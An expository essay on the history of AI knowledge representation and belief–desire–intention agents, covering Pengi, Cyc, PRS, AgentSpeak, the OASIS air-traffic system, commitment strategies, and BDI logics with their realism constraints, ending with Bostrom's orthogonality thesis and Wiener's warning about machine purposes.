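Some researchers welcomed the dependence that knowledge engineers were trying to limit. Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, described a program that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block into it. Pengi's play looked planned, but the program had no explicit model of the game's world. Chapman later wrote, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, that he was among several researchers who realized in 1985 that activity doesn't need plans.

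A conventional program would give every block a name and coordinates. *Situated Activity*, a university course page, contrasts an entry such as (at block-213 427 991) with Pengi's descriptions, such as "the block I'm pushing" or "the bee on the other side of this block next to me". Agre and Chapman called Pengi's approach *deictic* representation, after words like "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the speaker's situation.

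Such a description applies to whichever block currently has that role, so Pengi needs no separate rule for each block. In this respect its knowledge is more reusable than a plan for block-213. Pengi also doesn't have to work out which of a hundred blocks should fill a variable, which takes a lot of computation in planners that reason about named objects.

A representation built from roles such as "the bee on the other side of this block" is harder to reuse for a new purpose than one built from coordinates. If the player wants to arrange the blocks in a straight line and doesn't care about the bees, that role is useless, and somebody has to give the program new ones, such as "the next gap in the line". The coordinates would still be usable, although a program would have to do more work to get from them to an action.

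Pengi is good evidence that a program can act well without a purpose-neutral description of its surroundings. Agre and Chapman weren't trying to write such a description, so Pengi isn't evidence about whether people can.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years trying to build a knowledge base that could serve several purposes. He started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers the common sense that people use without noticing, which its staff wrote out by hand in a form of logic. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had by then taken about a hundred person-years, and that its staff had entered roughly a million axioms about 100,000 general concepts.

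Cyc's design addresses several of the earlier difficulties. Like McCarthy and Hayes, its builders separated what the knowledge base should contain from how to reason with it efficiently. They wrote the content in a general logical language and used specialized inference methods for speed. They also divided the knowledge into contexts, so that a statement could hold in one but not another. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in the context of a novel without vampires existing anywhere else.

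General statements can also save a lot of work. With 10,000 groups of animals and plants, there are nearly 50 million pairs, and someone could enter a separate fact for each pair with no members in common, such as that no mouse is a moose. The same facts follow from the classification and the rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. A program can use that rule to answer a question about moose, find a mistake in a list of species, or interpret a sentence.

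Cyc's clients had different purposes for it. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA wanted help preventing terrorism, Goldman Sachs detecting insider trading, and the Cleveland Clinic streamlining databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc was to find patients for the clinic's studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation to drain fluid from around the heart.

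To make this possible, Lucid, the company then selling Cyc's technology, added new information to the knowledge base and built a new interface for the doctors' questions. Adding medical facts is a smaller change than rewriting existing ones, and any general knowledge base would need some additions. The important question is how much the millions of existing statements contributed, because if most of the useful knowledge was new, the clinic could have built a specialized program instead.

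The most thorough recent assessment, Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), draws on extensive archival research and concludes that the project failed. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough hand-written knowledge, it would learn by reading and by doing its own experiments. By Liu's account, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, but it never reached that point.

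Judging by these totals and Lenat's figures from 1995, the work seems to have become hardly any easier. The staff entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year in the first decade, and the project averaged about 15,000 assertions per person-year overall. The two counts may not cover the same things, but the difference should be much larger if the system had begun to learn most of its knowledge for itself.

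Others have judged Cyc more favorably. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that many new ideas came out of it, including ways of representing context. Wolfram (2023) called it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, though he never managed to use it himself.

Liu's verdict is about Cyc as an attempt to build general intelligence, and Cyc could have failed at that while still holding knowledge that served many purposes. The decisive evidence would be a count of how many assertions Cyc used in answers for both of two unrelated clients. Neither a long list of clients nor the project's total cost shows how much knowledge they shared.

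## How a belief–desire–intention agent selects what to do

Belief–desire–intention agents combine the two sides of the declarative/procedural controversy by storing facts as statements and know-how as procedures. Most of them index each procedure by the goal or event it is meant to handle. An agent's beliefs are its information about its surroundings, its desires are the outcomes it has some reason to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

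The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that desire against others, but no longer has to once they intend to play. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a program design in which intentions save time by giving the agent a definite problem to work on and ruling out conflicting options.

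### Two inputs and too little time

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, arrived at the same three components from the engineering problem of managing aircraft approaching an airport. The system has to estimate arrival times, put the aircraft in a good order and direct the pilots accordingly. At any moment it could take several actions, such as asking an aircraft to change speed or take a longer path, so it needs a *selection function*, a procedure for choosing among them.

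The best action depends on the wind, the runway and the other aircraft, so the function needs information about the environment. No single observation can supply it, because the system gets wind readings from only some of the aircraft, at some places and times. The system therefore has to store what it has learned as beliefs and keep them up to date.

The best action also depends on what people want from the system. They might ask it to land flight QF001 at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01 while maximizing runway use, and all three may not be possible. The function's second input is therefore information about objectives and their priorities, which Rao and Georgeff call desires. Unlike the goal of a classical planner, an agent's desires may contradict one another.

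These two inputs would be enough if the system had unlimited time, because it could apply the selection function again after every change, as classical decision theory recommends. But the wind may shift during the calculation, and a system that keeps recalculating has less time to act. Ordinary programs have the opposite fault, because they run to the end without checking whether the result is still worth having. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff have the system store the function's latest output as its intentions and reconsider them only after significant changes.

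A selection function therefore needs two kinds of information, but a designer could still mix them in a single data structure. Rao and Georgeff accept that a system described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions doesn't need a separate structure for each. They also note that a system could generate its objectives on the spot instead of storing them. They keep separate records for practical reasons. The records are useful when the system has to communicate with people or other programs, and Rao and Georgeff expected them to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify.

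### One pass through the loop

Rao and Georgeff's interpreter has a record for each of the three components, along with a queue of events. It sets up the starting state and then repeats seven steps. Suppose the three-room robot is in A, the package is in C, and a user has just asked for "package in A":

1. `option-generator` reads the event queue and lists possible responses. The user's request is in the queue, so the list includes ways of fetching the package.
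2. `deliberate` selects some of these options. If the robot has two ways of fetching the package, or if another request has come in, it makes its choice here.
3. `update-intentions` adds the selected options to the intentions.
4. `execute` carries out one action, if an intention calls for one now. The robot moves to B.
5. `get-new-external-events` adds anything that has happened in the meantime to the queue. For example, somebody may have carried the package into B.
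6. `drop-successful-attitudes` removes desires that have come true and intentions that the agent has fulfilled. The package isn't in A yet, so both stay.
7. `drop-impossible-attitudes` removes whatever the agent can no longer achieve. Once the robot's beliefs include the package's new position, its intention to pick the package up in C has to go. The desire for the package to be in A stays, so a later pass can find another way to satisfy it.

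A goal enters this loop as an event, so a user can add one while the robot is working on something else. A classical planner, by contrast, receives its goal before it starts planning.

Rao and Georgeff described the loop as an idealization. It assumes the program can work out everything that follows from its beliefs, desires and intentions, which no program can do in general. To make the loop practical, they restricted what the agent stores. Its beliefs are only simple facts about the present state, with no "or" or "if … then". The robot can record that the package is in C, but not that it is in either B or C.

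### Facts and know-how

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was one of the first programs of this kind. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) tested it on Flakey, a robot at the institute that had built Shakey. They imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. On its way to fetch a wrench, it might notice a warning light for one of the station's jets, deal with the fault and then go back for the wrench.

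PRS had a successor called dMARS. In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak, a small programming language based on the same ideas, and Jason is a later platform that runs an extended version of it. The systems use different names for similar parts:

| What the agent stores | PRS | AgentSpeak and Jason |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | Database | Belief base |
| Know-how | Knowledge areas | Plans |
| When to use the know-how | Invocation condition | Triggering event and context condition |
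| Work in progress | Process stack | Intentions |

A "plan" here is a recipe that somebody has written in advance, and an agent's plan library holds all of its plans. Each plan has three parts. The *triggering event*, such as a new goal, makes the plan relevant. The *context condition* lists what the agent must believe for the plan to be applicable. The *body* lists the steps, which can be actions or subgoals. The agent looks in the library for a plan to achieve a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so it can start acting before it has settled the details of later steps.

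Flakey's knowledge illustrates how PRS separates facts from know-how. The database recorded which rooms were on which corridors and how the corridors connected, while the knowledge areas held the procedures for planning a route. To send Flakey to a different office, a user only had to change the name in the goal. If somebody moved offices, the user had to update a fact in the database. But a new type of errand could require a new knowledge area.

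Georgeff and Lansky relied heavily on ready-made procedures because a planner may have to search an enormous number of possibilities before it can act, and because much of the information it needs may become available only after it has started acting. For instance, a driver going to the airport decides which lane to take while driving.

These procedures are also a kind of knowledge. Rao and Georgeff call plans "a special form of beliefs", and Bratman and colleagues suggest that a plan library consists of beliefs about which actions help achieve which effects. Georgeff repeated the point in a panel discussion published as *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), adding that plans deserve their own component because they are important in computation.

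If plans count as knowledge, a BDI agent only partly separates knowledge from goals. It can use its facts for any goal, but it looks up its plans by the goals that a programmer anticipated.

### A plan for A and none for B

In AgentSpeak, the three-room robot could start with these beliefs and one plan:

```
robot_in(a).
package_in(c).
next(a,b).  next(b,a).
next(b,c).  next(c,b).

+!package_in(a) : robot_in(a) & package_in(c)
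   <- move(a,b); move(b,c); pick_up(c);
      move(c,b); move(b,a); put_down(a).
```

The symbols `+!` mean that the agent has acquired a goal. The context condition comes after the colon and the body after the arrow. Given the goal "package in A", the agent finds the plan, checks the two facts in the context condition and starts the six steps.

If the user asks for "package in B" instead, the agent finds no plan triggered by that goal, so the goal fails. This happens even though the agent's beliefs include the positions of the robot and the package and the layout of the rooms, and the robot can perform all five actions needed. More generally, "an agent with no plans has no options," according to *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multiagent systems.

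The agent also lacks the action descriptions that STRIPS used to build new plans. Its AgentSpeak program contains only the names of the actions. The agent can have the robot's motors carry out `move(a,b)` and then use the sensors to detect where the robot has ended up, but it has no record of what the action is supposed to do. Somebody would have to describe the actions before a planner attached to this agent could build plans.

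A programmer who expects requests for other rooms can replace the destination with a variable:

```
+!package_in(X) : package_in(X) <- true.

+!package_in(X) : package_in(Y)
   <- !robot_in(Y); pick_up(Y);
      !robot_in(X); put_down(X).
```

The first plan applies when the package is already in the right room. The second sends the robot to the package, wherever it is, and then to the destination. With a few more plans for getting the robot to a given room, the agent can deliver to all three rooms, and the user can change the destination without editing the plan library. A few general plans cover many cases here, just as a single rule replaced a table of responses in universal planning.

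Other goals still fail. If the user asks the robot to hold the package, the agent has no plan for that goal, even though the robot picks the package up during every delivery. The pick-up is a step in a delivery plan, and the interpreter, unlike STRIPS, doesn't search stored plans for useful pieces. If the robot is already holding the package when a delivery request arrives, that request fails too, because neither context condition holds. Someone can fix each gap by adding one plan, but only after noticing the gap.

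The slides include a longer example, written in a version of PRS called JAM, in which an agent stacks three blocks. Its goal is the single term `blocks_stacked`, which doesn't specify where each block goes. The body of the plan filed under that term specifies this by putting Block 3 on the table, Block 2 on Block 3 and Block 1 on Block 2. Two other plans, for putting one block on another and for clearing a block, use variables and would work for any tower.

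To get a different tower, a user could reuse those two plans but would have to write a new top-level plan or request the blocks in the right order. Block 1 starts on Block 2. If the user first requests Block 1 on Block 2, which is already true, and then Block 2 on Block 3, the agent clears Block 2 by moving Block 1 to the table and leaves Block 1 there. The Sussman anomaly involves the same kind of interference. The original program avoids it because its programmer worked out the order and wrote it into the plan, so the order is goal-specific guidance.

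### Goals to do and goals to be

An AgentSpeak goal such as `package_in(a)` works more like the name of a procedure, although it looks like a description of a state. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan) distinguishes *procedural* goals, or "goals to do", from *declarative* goals, or goals "to be". A procedural goal commits the agent to carrying out some steps. A declarative goal describes a state, and the agent drops the goal once it believes that state holds.

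Suppose a programmer mistakenly ends the plan for "package in A" one move early, so the robot puts the package down in B. After carrying out the plan, an agent with a procedural goal would treat the goal as achieved, whereas an agent with a declarative goal would compare the goal with its beliefs, find that the package is in the wrong room and keep the goal.

De Silva and colleagues classify PRS, Jason and the original version of the language 3APL as treating goals as procedural, and GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL as treating them as declarative. Programmers can get much of the effect of declarative goals in a procedural language. In 2006, Jomi Hübner and colleagues showed how to write plans in Jason that give a goal conditions for success and failure. The first plan for `package_in(X)` above already lets the agent stop if the package is where it should be. Adding the test `?package_in(X)`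 to the end of the second plan would catch the mistake about room B.

Goals in PRS could also cover a period of time. Georgeff and Lansky provided one symbol for making a condition true by the end of the period, one for testing it at the start and one for preserving it throughout. A user could ask the robot to keep a door closed while it fetched something, almost twenty years before PDDL3 gave planners a standard notation for such requests. PRS still needed a procedure that achieved the goal, so the notation alone didn't let the robot do more.

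Georgeff thought that storing goals also helps an agent recover from failure, and he gave the example of a traveller who misses a train. The traveller can find another route because she remembers where she wanted to go. A conventional program keeps no record of what each subroutine is for, so it can't recover unless a programmer has anticipated the failure. If the three-room robot drops the package in B on the way to A, it can look for another plan as long as it still has the goal.

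That helps only if the library contains a suitable plan. Making "package in B" a declarative goal would let the first robot recognize success, but the robot would still have no way to achieve the goal.

They also make it important how a user combines requests. In languages with declarative goals, submitting "A on B and B on C" as one goal requires both facts to hold in the same state. If the user submits them as two goals, they don't have to hold together, so the agent could put A on B, drop that goal as achieved, and then take A off again to move B onto C.

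### Calling a planner at run time

Another remedy is to let the agent make new plans. Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues argued in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems* that a fixed library limits an agent to situations its designer foresaw. Writing a plan for every conceivable situation would probably make the library so large that it lost some of its speed advantage. Ginsberg had made a similar objection to universal plans.

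Meneguzzi and colleagues used the fact that a BDI agent has most of what a classical planner needs:

| BDI agent | Planner |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Starting state |
| Actions and capabilities | Action descriptions |
| Selected goals | Goal |

X-BDI, an agent model based on logic, originally used a very slow form of logical reasoning to work out whether it could achieve a desire. A later version passes the problem to Graphplan, a planner from the 1990s that finds a plan if one exists and otherwise establishes that there is none.

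From its unsatisfied desires whose conditions hold, the agent selects a consistent and achievable set, favoring those with higher priority. A desire is achievable only if the planner can find a plan for it. The agent adopts the chosen desires as its "primary intentions", and the actions in the plan become its "relative intentions".

With this arrangement, the three-room robot can achieve the goal "package in B" without anyone writing a plan for it. The planner receives the current beliefs, the descriptions of the three actions and the new goal, and returns the five steps. The planner could also find a way for the robot to hold the package, since the effects of picking it up are now in an action description instead of implicit in a delivery plan.

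The agent then takes on a planner's weaknesses too. A planner normally assumes that the starting state won't change while it is working. Bratman and colleagues criticized planners for this assumption, and it was one of the reasons for building agents with plan libraries. The planner also requires action descriptions that an agent like the AgentSpeak robot never needed. Adding a planner to an existing system can therefore mean writing down a lot of knowledge that the system's programmers had left implicit.

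### Aircraft and pilots

Rao and Georgeff illustrated their design with OASIS, an air-traffic system under trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for the whole airport, including one that modelled the wind and one that decided the order of landing. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. During the trials, OASIS received live data from the airport's radar and ran alongside the existing system.

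Each aircraft agent had the goal of arriving at a particular time. When the sequencing agent worked out a better order, it could replace an aircraft's goal with a new arrival time, and the aircraft agent could use the same plans to meet it.

The plans themselves contained another objective, saving fuel. An aircraft can often meet its arrival time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the library contained only the routes that used the least fuel, because the designers had decided in advance that saving fuel mattered more than any benefit of the other routes. An airport that wanted to keep aircraft away from houses at night, for example, could not do so by changing the arrival times. Somebody would have to add other routes to the library, even if the agents' beliefs about the wind and the aircraft were still correct. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline included a similar judgement.

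PRS and dMARS also controlled simulated pilots in a program for modelling air combat. FORTRAN rules had previously represented the pilots' reasoning, and changing their tactics took two months. After the developers replaced these rules with plans, changing tactics took less than a day. Rao and Georgeff attributed such gains to a language that let users write down their knowledge directly, and to users being able to add a plan without changing the existing ones.

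This is an impressive improvement, although the people reporting it helped develop the approach and don't say how large the changes were. A new tactic is a new way for a pilot to pursue a goal such as intercepting another aircraft, so the figure is evidence that plans are easy to replace. It doesn't show that one set of plans can serve many goals.

### When to abandon a plan

An agent that can receive a new goal at any time also needs a rule for when to give up what it is doing. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A *single-minded* agent accepts changes in its beliefs and drops an intention once it is fulfilled or becomes impossible. An *open-minded* agent also drops intentions when its desires change.

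The difference matters if a user replaces a goal halfway through. Suppose the robot is in B, carrying the package to A, when the user decides the package should stay in B. A blindly committed robot continues to A, and so does a single-minded one, because it can still reach A. Only the open-minded robot puts the package down. Storing the goal separately, as all three may do, doesn't ensure that a new goal affects what the robot does next.

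*Practical Reasoning Agents* illustrates this with a household robot called Willie, whose owner sends him for a beer. When the owner says "never mind", Willie brings it anyway. The manufacturer then modifies him to keep each commitment until he fulfills it or it becomes impossible. Willie fetches the last bottle, smashes it and reports that the commitment has become impossible.

In OASIS, the sequencing agent was single-minded. It kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or the next aircraft could no longer arrive on time. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent didn't recalculate the order, even though a better one might have become available.

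Bratman and colleagues gave their agent a more flexible rule. A filter discards options that are incompatible with the agent's existing plans, so the agent doesn't spend time considering them. The designer can specify exceptions that override the filter, such as a warning light that appears while the robot is fetching a wrench. An agent with too many exceptions constantly reconsiders its plans, while one with too few ignores serious problems.

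The best setting depends on how quickly the world changes and how long planning takes. Suppose the three-room robot is bringing the package from C to A. It needs two minutes to make a plan and one minute for each step, including steps that fail. In one case nothing unexpected happens, and in the other somebody carries the package to B just as the robot gets there.

| When the robot replans | Package stays in C | Package moves to B |
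|---|---|---|
| Only after finishing the whole plan | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Before every step | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Only if the package moves | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |

The first robot loses time by walking to C and back unnecessarily, and the second by repeatedly remaking plans it already has. The third does best in both cases, but only because it can tell immediately and without effort which changes matter. Rao and Georgeff make the same assumption when they argue that an agent can limit how often it reconsiders.

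David Kinny and Georgeff tested such policies in 1991. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated environment for studying agents. A robot moved around a grid collecting points, which appeared, disappeared and changed in value while it planned and moved. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast these changes happened and measured how efficiently the robot collected points.

The slides summarize the results for two extremes: "bold" agents, which never stopped to reconsider, and "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every action. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed when a plan had become hopeless and could take advantage of new opportunities.

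In the panel discussion, Georgeff called an agent "bold" if it commits to its plans but replans at crucial times, like the third robot in the table. He concluded that an agent should neither replan after every change nor keep to its plans regardless. Researchers who later repeated and extended the experiments found that the value of filtering out options depended significantly on the environment. The robot's goal in Kinny and Georgeff's tests was always to collect points, so the tests measured how well an agent copes with changing facts, not how well it would cope with a user who kept changing the goal.

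## How BDI logics tie desires to beliefs

A BDI logic is a set of rules for reasoning about what an agent believes, desires and intends. Researchers use these logics to specify how an agent should behave and to check designs against that specification. Rao and Georgeff set out an influential version in 1991, and La Torre and Parlato still used its account of beliefs and desires in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (2020). The logics describe beliefs and desires separately but restrict which desires an agent can have alongside its beliefs.

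### Two sets of worlds

Suppose there is now a door between rooms A and B, and a long corridor from C around to A. The robot is in C, holding the package. It doesn't know whether the door is open or locked, so it considers two worlds possible, one for each case.

In *possible-worlds semantics*, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. The robot holds the package in both worlds, so it believes that it is holding the package. It believes neither that the door is open nor that it is locked.

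BDI logics represent desires with a second set of worlds, the ones the agent wants to be in. The agent desires whatever is true in all of them. A third set represents intentions in the same way.

Each of Rao and Georgeff's worlds is a tree. Its branches represent the options the robot hasn't yet decided between, which here are the short route through the door and the long route along the corridor. The logic uses several worlds to represent what the robot doesn't know.

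### Splitting a decision tree

Rao and Georgeff showed how to get these worlds from a *decision tree*, a diagram of choices, chance events and the numerical value, or payoff, of each outcome. The robot's tree begins with a choice between the two routes. Each route leads to a chance event, which is whether the door is open. Suppose the door has a 0.8 probability of being open, and the package contains a newspaper that the user would like soon.

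The procedure removes the chance events by making a copy of the tree for each state of the door:

| World | Probability | Payoff, short route | Payoff, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.8 | 10 | 6 |
| Door locked | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

Rao and Georgeff explain in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991, online edition 2013) that each state needs its own copy of the tree. Splitting the tree separately at each chance event would produce impossible worlds, such as one where the door is open if the robot takes the short route and locked if it takes the long one.

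In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff then divide the information in the table between two relations. They put the probabilities in the *belief relation*, which specifies the worlds the agent considers possible. They put the payoffs in the *desire relation*, which contains the same two trees with a value on each branch.

To choose a route, the robot can multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. The short route is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the long route is worth 6, so the robot takes the short one. If the package contains urgent medicine, the user might change the payoff for meeting a locked door from 0 to −20, leaving the probabilities, worlds and branches the same. The short route is then worth 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot takes the long one.

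This separates knowledge from goals cleanly, but it is limited because the payoffs belong to branches of particular worlds. If the robot learns that the corridor may be flooded, it has new worlds to consider, and somebody has to supply payoffs for them.

The robot's choice also depends on its decision rule, which is in neither relation. Under the *maximin* rule, an agent picks the option with the best worst case. With the newspaper, the worst case is 0 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so a maximin robot takes the long route, even though it has the same beliefs and payoffs as the robot that took the short one.

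Rao and Georgeff's example is Phil, a politician who can defend his seat in the House of Representatives or run for the Senate. Keeping the House seat is worth 200, winning the Senate seat 300 and losing the Senate race 100. He can hold an opinion poll first, and there is a 42 per cent chance that the result will favour a Senate run. If Phil maximizes expected value, he intends to hold the poll and run for the Senate only if the result is favourable. If he uses maximin, he intends to run for the House whatever the result.

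### Desires and goals

The papers on BDI logic don't use "desire" and "goal" consistently. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) define goals as mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen and believes it can achieve. Their 1995 paper uses "desires" instead, with a footnote explaining that desires, unlike goals, may be incompatible with one another.

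The logic in the 1995 paper requires desires to be consistent. Suppose the robot desires the package both to be in A at noon and not to be in A at noon. The rules require at least one desire world, and both desires would have to be true in it, which is impossible. The "desires" of 1995 are therefore closer to the "goals" of 1991 than to desires in the everyday sense. An air-traffic system with conflicting requests has to choose among them before this logic can represent its desires.

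According to Khan's 2007 survey, *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, other researchers have called the basic attitude "choice", "wish" or "preference". Some definitions also include a belief. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose work Rao and Georgeff were partly responding to, say that an agent has an *achievement goal* only if it wants something to become true and believes that it is false now. A change of belief can therefore end such a goal even if the agent still wants the same thing. The constraints below apply to the second set of worlds, called the desire worlds here whichever word a paper uses.

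### Three kinds of realism

Good estimates of probabilities and payoffs are often unavailable. For such cases, Rao and Georgeff replace probabilities with yes-or-no beliefs and payoffs with yes-or-no desires. The open door and the locked door then count equally as possibilities, although one is four times as likely as the other.

In this simpler setting, researchers added *realism* constraints, which link the desire worlds to the belief worlds. Three of them are well known:

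| Constraint | Condition on the worlds | A desire it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every desire world is also a belief world | The lights staying on after six, when the robot is sure they will go off |
| Strong realism | Every belief world has a matching desire world, which is the same tree or a pruned copy of it | Going through the door, when it may be locked |
| Weak realism | At least one world is in both sets | Going through the door, when the robot is sure it is locked |

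Realism comes from Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), in which each world is a single timeline instead of a tree. Realism prevents an agent from having impossible goals, but it also gives the agent goals it has no reason to have. If the lights go off at six in every belief world, they also go off at six in every desire world, so the robot has to desire that they go off. Likewise, an agent that believes the earth is round must have the goal that the earth be round.

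Strong realism, which Rao and Georgeff proposed in 1991, doesn't have this effect, because an agent can also have desire worlds that match none of its beliefs. But it requires the agent to believe that whatever it desires is an option. In the world where the door is locked, no branch goes through the door, and pruning the tree can't add one. The robot therefore can't desire to go through the door unless it is sure the door is open.

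Weak realism permits that desire as long as the robot considers an open door possible. It excludes only desires for things the agent is sure can't happen. Realism excludes the same desires and differs from weak realism only in the desires it adds.

### The patient and the dentist

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. She doesn't intend the pain and would gladly avoid it. A logic has the *side-effect problem* if it implies that she intends the pain whenever she intends the filling and believes that it will hurt.

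Realism leads to this result if the same condition also applies to intentions, so that every intention world is a desire world and every desire world is a belief world. In all of the patient's belief worlds, a filling comes with pain. Her intention worlds are among these, and she gets the filling in every one of them, so she is also in pain in every one and, by definition, intends the pain.

*Heterogeneous BDI Agents I* (Fasli, 2001) gives a more serious case. An agent intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. Under realism, it also intends to kill the children. People disagree about how much the difference between intending the deaths and only foreseeing them matters morally, but this logic can't express that difference.

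Cohen and Levesque gave a partial answer. They defined an intention as a kind of *persistent goal*, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. If the patient later came to believe that the filling wouldn't hurt, she would drop pain as a goal, although she hadn't achieved it and still could. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and she never intended it. But, as Rao and Georgeff objected, this answer doesn't cover a patient who goes on believing that fillings hurt.

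Strong realism handles her case too. Take one belief world with two branches, going to the dentist, which brings a filling and pain, and staying at home. The patient can have two desire worlds:

1. the belief world with the "stay at home" branch removed, where she gets the filling and the pain;
2. a world that matches none of her beliefs, where she gets the filling without the pain.

She desires the filling because she gets it in both worlds, but not the pain, which occurs in only one. The same construction works for her intentions. She still believes that the filling will hurt, so she can decide to take a painkiller with her.

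Weak realism also lets her desire the filling without desiring the pain. This is easiest to see if each world is a single timeline, as in Cohen and Levesque's logic. The patient then has two belief worlds, one where she gets the filling and the pain and one where she stays at home. Her desire worlds can be the first of these and a world where she gets the filling without the pain. Both sets contain the first world, as weak realism requires, and she gets the filling in both desire worlds but the pain in only one.

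Both constraints let the patient desire a filling without desiring everything she believes comes with it. They don't let her desire a painless filling, because she is sure there is no such thing.

The solution lets the patient intend a filling without intending the side effects she *believes* will follow, but she still intends anything that follows by logic alone. For example, she intends "a filling or an extraction", because that is true in every world where she gets a filling. She also intends every logical truth, such as that it will either rain or not rain. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that most logics based on possible worlds, including theirs, have this weakness.

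### Consistency without completeness

Bratman, whose philosophy inspired the BDI model, held that an agent's intentions should be consistent with its beliefs, but that the agent need not believe it will do what it intends (the *asymmetry thesis*). For example, it is irrational for an agent to intend to deliver a package while believing that the delivery is impossible, but the agent can rationally intend to deliver it without being sure of success.

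*Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, a set of notes, describes Bratman's requirement as a standard of rationality. People can have intentions that conflict with their beliefs, but they can be criticized for it. In a BDI logic the same requirement is an axiom, so the logic can't describe an agent that violates it.

Rao and Georgeff extended the thesis to every pair of attitudes, which gives nine principles. Three are about consistency, such as that an agent shouldn't desire what it believes impossible. The other six say that having one attitude must not force the agent to have another. Fasli sets out how the three constraints compare:

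| Constraint | Principles met | Links that it wrongly forces | Avoids the side-effect problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 6 of 9 | From beliefs to desires, from beliefs to intentions, from desires to intentions | No |
| Strong realism | 6 of 9 | From intentions to beliefs, from intentions to desires, from desires to beliefs | Yes |
| Weak realism | 9 of 9 | None | Yes |

Strong realism fails by being too restrictive. If the door may be locked, the robot can't intend to go through it, even though trying the door could be sensible. Rao and Georgeff recognized the trade-off in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991). Their first logic had solved all the side-effect problems but captured only a weak form of the asymmetry thesis. The paper combined ideas from that logic and from Cohen and Levesque's to do better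 on both.

Weak realism isn't necessarily the best choice for every agent, even though it meets all nine principles. Fasli argues that an air-traffic controller should be strictly cautious, whereas an agent trading on a stock exchange has to take some risks. She proposes four further constraints for "bold" agents like the trader. Rao and Georgeff also doubted that one set of axioms could suit every agent, and described twelve possible systems.

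Célia da Costa Pereira and Andrea Tettamanzi later tried to restore some of the detail that the yes-or-no version had removed. They based a version of the asymmetry thesis on possibility theory, a mathematical treatment of how possible or certain something is, and report that their version avoids the side-effect problem.

### Which outcomes to want

Under all three constraints, a change in beliefs can force a change in desires. If the robot discovers that the door is locked and will stay locked, it has to stop desiring to go through the door. But neither the discovery nor the constraints determine what it should desire instead. It could desire to take the package to A by the corridor, to put it down in B or to keep holding it, all of which are feasible.

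The version with probabilities and payoffs is equally permissive. Rao and Georgeff require the probabilities of the belief worlds to add up to one, but they set no comparable condition on the payoffs. A user could assign a delivery a payoff of 10, 10,000 or −10, and the robot's beliefs would still satisfy every rule.

Realism requires an agent to desire some things, but only those it believes will happen whatever it does. None of the constraints concerns whether an outcome is good, for the agent or anyone else.

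A designer could add such a rule. For instance, an axiom that the robot never desires to keep medicine from a patient would be compatible with the rest of the logic. The published systems lack such axioms because Rao and Georgeff were trying to answer other questions, so the omission is not evidence for a general claim about minds, such as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

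## How the design entered general accounts of intelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the orthogonality thesis in 2012, more than fifty years after the first version of GPS. Between those dates, several influential writers described intelligence in general as working much like a planner, with knowledge kept separate from a goal supplied from elsewhere. They may have taken the idea from planners. The evidence for this is strong where a writer credits AI programs, weaker where a writer only uses the same vocabulary, and weakest where the ideas are only similar.

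Citations are an imperfect guide to influence. In his 1983 history of the field's disputes, Newell described the links in prefaces and references as a web that scientists weave to make their science coherent. Influence can also go uncited. As a student, Newell took every class taught by George Polya, a mathematician who wrote about heuristic problem solving, but the early papers on GPS and its predecessor don't cite Polya. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, suspect that Polya influenced the work anyway, and report that Newell suspected it too.

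### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He warned that anyone who uses one should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

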